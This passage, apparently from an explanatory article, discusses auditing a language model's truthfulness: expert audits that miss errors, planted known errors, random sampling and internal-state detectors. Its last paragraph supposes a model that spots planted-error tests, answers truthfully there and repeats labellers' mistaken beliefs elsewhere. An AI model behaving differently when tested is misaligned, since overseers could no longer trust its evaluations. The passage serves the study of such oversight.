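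Experts also miss mistakes. If they catch only half of them, finding none in a sample of 100 answers is consistent with an error rate of up to 5.9%. If they catch a fifth, the rate could be up to about 15%. The developer can estimate the share of mistakes that experts catch by adding some answers with known errors to the sample and counting how many the experts find.

Random sampling is inefficient at finding rare errors. If the model is always wrong about a special case that makes up 1% of questions, a random sample of 100 questions misses that case 37% of the time. The developer can also have experts check a second set of suspicious answers, such as those where a truth probe disagrees with the model. Mallen and colleagues also built detectors that flag unusual internal states. The best detector, trained only on Alice's easy questions, separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an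 AUC of 0.95. The developer can't use this second set to estimate the overall error rate, because its answers were chosen for looking suspicious.

### Failures that these tests miss

Expert audits can't detect a mistake that all the experts share. Mersenne's claim that 2^67 − 1 is prime stood for more than 200 years, and a panel that trusted it would have marked a model wrong for contradicting it. Adding known errors to the sample doesn't help, because the developer can add only errors that somebody has already recognised.

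Planted errors have the same limitation. The pretraining data usually contains the correction to a familiar misconception as well as the mistake, so the model has a true answer to give. But on a question beyond current human knowledge, the model may have seen only the mistake. A method could pass every planted-error test and still produce a model that repeats mistaken human beliefs on such questions.

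Models might also behave differently in tests. Canavan and colleagues note that their experiments don't cover models that deliberately interfere with attempts to elicit the truth. A model that recognised a planted error as a test could answer truthfully there and follow the labellers' beliefs elsewhere. Random audits of answers from real use give the model less opportunity to do this, but only on questions that the experts can judge.
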